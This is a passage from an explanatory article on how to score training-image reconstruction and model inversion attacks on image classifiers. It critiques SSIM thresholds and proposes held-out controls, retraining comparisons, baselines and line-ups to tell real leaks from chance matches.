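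Averaging the best candidates adds the risk that noise alone will produce a close match. Suppose that all 100,000 candidates are independent random noise, each the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The best one has a correlation of only about 0.08 with any given picture. The averaging rule that Buzaglo and colleagues use for MLPs would include about three quarters of these candidates, because their distances from the picture are so similar, and would exclude only those that resemble it least. When the included candidates are averaged, their faint resemblances to the picture add up while the noise largely cancels, so the average has a correlation of about 0.9 with the picture. This would happen with any picture, including one taken after the network had finished training.

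This problem cannot have been widespread in the published experiments, because most training images there have low scores. A single candidate with a correlation of 0.2 is enough to exclude the noise under the rule for MLPs, while the looser rule for convolutional networks requires a correlation of about 0.4. Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring only the nearest candidate, which Buzaglo and colleagues consider sufficient.

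A larger training set also offers more chances to find a match. When Wen and colleagues increased the number of training photographs of faces from 1,000 to 20,000, the average SSIM for Revealer rose from 0.101 to 0.162. Yet when GPT-4o compared candidates with one fixed photograph at a time, it most often chose those from the smallest set. The SSIM may have risen simply because each candidate had about 20 photographs of the right person to match instead of one.

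### Why the margin matters

The best reply to these objections is that the high scores belong to margin images, which the theory predicts an attacker can recover. Chance matches should be just as common among images far from the decision boundary. Matches due to resemblance to a typical member of the class should, if anything, be more common there, since images near the boundary are often unusual.

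Habani and colleagues found the same pattern with three optimisers, and their Adam networks also serve as a rough control. These networks had the same design, number of training images and matching procedure as the Muon networks, but almost none of their candidates scored above 0.4 on CIFAR-10 with a prior on the pixel range. If generic pictures and a search for the best match were enough to score above 0.4, the Adam candidates should have done so too. The comparison isn't perfect, because the attack uses a different loss for each optimiser, and a smoothness prior brought Adam's average on the ten-class task fairly close to the threshold.

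The margin pattern is good evidence that a network has leaked some of its training images, but it cannot confirm each match, because a margin image can also pass by chance. The pattern could also arise if margin images tended to be plainer than the rest and therefore easier to match. It is of little use when nearly every image lies close to the margin, as in the network that Buzaglo and colleagues trained on 5,000 images. Only about 1% of those images passed, so even a low rate of chance matches could account for many of those passes.

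### Comparing counts between networks

The choice of images can change which attack scores higher. The table gives the average SSIM that Wen and colleagues report for VGG16 networks trained on 20,000 images.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDream | 0.052 | 0.688 | 0.346 |
| Inv-Alignment | 0.054 | 0.445 | 0.328 |
| DeepInversion | 0.471 | 0.208 | 0.153 |
| Revealer | 0.458 | 0.280 | 0.162 |
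| KEDMI | 0.531 | 0.265 | 0.167 |

DeepDream has the lowest SSIM of the five attacks on MNIST and the highest on the other two collections. On faces, its SSIM is about twice that of Revealer and KEDMI, although Wen and colleagues found that those two produced the better faces and that DeepDream performed poorly. On CIFAR-10, only DeepDream and Inv-Alignment have an average SSIM above 0.4, and their candidates matched the fewest training images, about 14 for DeepDream and six for Inv-Alignment.

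Other measures do not settle such disagreements. For faces, DeepDream had a much higher SSIM than MI-Face (0.346 against 0.023) but a slightly worse Fréchet inception distance (FID). The absolute correlation between SSIM and FID was 0.465 across all the attacks and 0.597 across the three that use a generator and give the best images. Coverage also depends on the measure used to choose the nearest training image. For the attack by Haim and colleagues on faces, it was 24% with SSIM and 0.57% with PSNR. Wen and colleagues conclude that these measures can separate good attacks from bad ones when the difference is large, but often do not match human perception when it is small.

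The attacker's assumptions can also move a score across the threshold while the network, and the information in its weights, stays the same. In the experiments by Habani and colleagues, a penalty on pixels outside the legal range raised the average for the best 30 pairs from 0.383 to 0.452 for SGD on ten-class CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the same penalty raised Muon's average from 0.431 to 0.637. Counts of scores above 0.4 are therefore not comparable between attacks with and without a strong prior. They are also not comparable if the attacks use different numbers of candidates, or if only one uses one-to-one matching.

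Comparisons within a single experiment are much safer. Muon had the highest average for the best 30 pairs in all 18 combinations of task and prior, even though the scores varied a good deal. Buzaglo and colleagues obtained 101 good reconstructions from a ten-class network and 40 from a two-class network. These counts are also fairly comparable, because both networks were trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images and had nearly the same design.

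The rate of false matches can differ between networks even within one experiment. In an example from model inversion given by Ho and colleagues, the usual test put the success rate about 12 percentage points higher against a ResNet-18 than against another network, MaxViT, while Gemini's judgements put it about 2 points lower. The usual test had wrongly accepted 90% of the failed candidates from the ResNet-18 and 77% of those from MaxViT.

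### Scoring held-out images

A researcher can measure false matches by taking images that the network never saw, from the same source as the training images, and running them through the whole procedure with the same candidates. Suppose 40 of a network's 500 training images have a candidate with an SSIM above 0.4, and so do 15 of 500 held-out images.

The network never trained on those 15 pictures, so they must have passed because of general resemblance, plain regions or luck. About as many training images should pass for the same reasons. Training on the images therefore accounts for an estimated 25 of the 40 matches, or 5% of the training set instead of 8%. The 95% confidence interval is about 11 to 39 images. It is probably too narrow, because it treats the images as independent when they all share one pool of candidates.

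The scores can help identify which 25 images leaked, something the control does not show. If 12 training images and no held-out images score above 0.6, most of those 12 are probably real reconstructions. A researcher could also use the scores to set the threshold, for example where only 1% of held-out images pass. This works best if the paper shows every score for both groups, so that readers can see where the distributions separate.

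Subtracting the held-out matches also makes comparisons between networks fairer. If a second network had 60 matches among its training images and 45 among held-out images, its raw count would be higher than the first network's 40, but its estimated leak would be only 15 images.

The researcher should process the held-out control images in the same way as the training images and remove any near-duplicates of training images from the held-out set, since CIFAR-10 is known to contain them. One-to-one matching stops a single blurry candidate from counting many times, but the two groups must then be matched separately so that a candidate matched to one group is still available to the other. It would also be useful to plot the held-out images' scores against the network's output. If held-out images near the decision boundary scored as high as margin images do, the margin pattern would be due to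 the kind of image found there and not to a leak.

The control must also use the attack's own candidates. When Ho and colleagues tested an evaluation classifier, it wrongly accepted only 0.94% of unrelated face photographs, each assigned a random name, but 89% of the attack's failed candidates. Testing with the unrelated photographs alone would have missed this high error rate.

### Retraining, baselines and line-ups

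Held-out images show how many matches are false on average. To find out whether a particular image leaked, the researcher has to retrain the network without it and repeat the attack. Doing this separately for 500 images would take a lot of computation, but two training runs can cover all of them. The researcher trains one network on set A and another on set B, so each image is a training image for one network and a held-out image for the other. The researcher then attacks both networks and scores every image against both groups of candidates. If a picture of a frog matches candidates only from the network trained on it, that is evidence of a leak. A plain blue sky might match candidates from both networks, in which case the match is not evidence that it leaked.

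A cheaper option is to compare each score with a baseline. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* recommends reporting how much a reconstruction improves on what the attacker could already have guessed. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a measure of this kind by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, the relative data leakage value:

$$\text{RDLV} = \frac{\text{SSIM}(T, I) - \text{SSIM}(T, P)}{\text{SSIM}(T, P)},$$

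where $T$ is the training image, $I$ the reconstruction and $P$ a reference image, such as the average of other pictures of the same kind. If the reconstruction scores 0.45 and the reference 0.30, the value is 0.5. If the reference already scores 0.43, the value is only about 0.05, although the reconstruction passes the 0.4 threshold just the same. The ratio becomes unreliable when the reference scores close to zero. A poor reconstruction with a score of 0.05 gets a value of 4 if the reference scores 0.01. The plain difference between the two scores avoids this.

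A line-up would test whether people see the likeness between a candidate and its matched training image, and whether that likeness is specific to one image. Viewers would see the candidate and ten pictures, made up of the training image and nine held-out images of the same class, and try to pick the original. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The nine should be the held-out images most similar to the training image, because dissimilar ones would be easy to rule out. The candidate should be a single output of the attack. If the researcher averaged several candidates chosen for their likeness to the training image, some of the likeness could come from that choice.

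### Where the rule is good enough

The 0.4 threshold works well for sorting candidate reconstructions. An attack can produce 100,000 of them, and a quick score lets researchers find the few dozen pairs worth looking at. The threshold is also adequate for comparing settings of one attack on one network, or for comparing networks that share the same kind of training images and the same scoring procedure, as long as the differences are large. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, a count of reconstructions scoring above 0.4, together with published image pairs and a clear margin pattern, is convincing evidence that the weights reveal some training images.

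The number of reconstructions that score above 0.4 is weaker evidence of how many training images leaked than of whether any did. Estimating how many leaked requires a control that compares the reconstructions with held-out images. On MNIST, even showing that any leaked requires this control, because typical digits can pass the threshold. To show that one particular image leaked, such as a patient's scan in a dispute, a researcher would need to retrain the network without it or find a distinctive detail in the reconstruction that the attacker could not have guessed.

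The 0.4 threshold should not be used to declare a network safe. If no image scores above 0.4, this shows only that the attack, with the settings used, did not closely reproduce any training image at the same pixel positions. Someone who knows a patient might still recognise their face in a reconstruction that scores 0.35.
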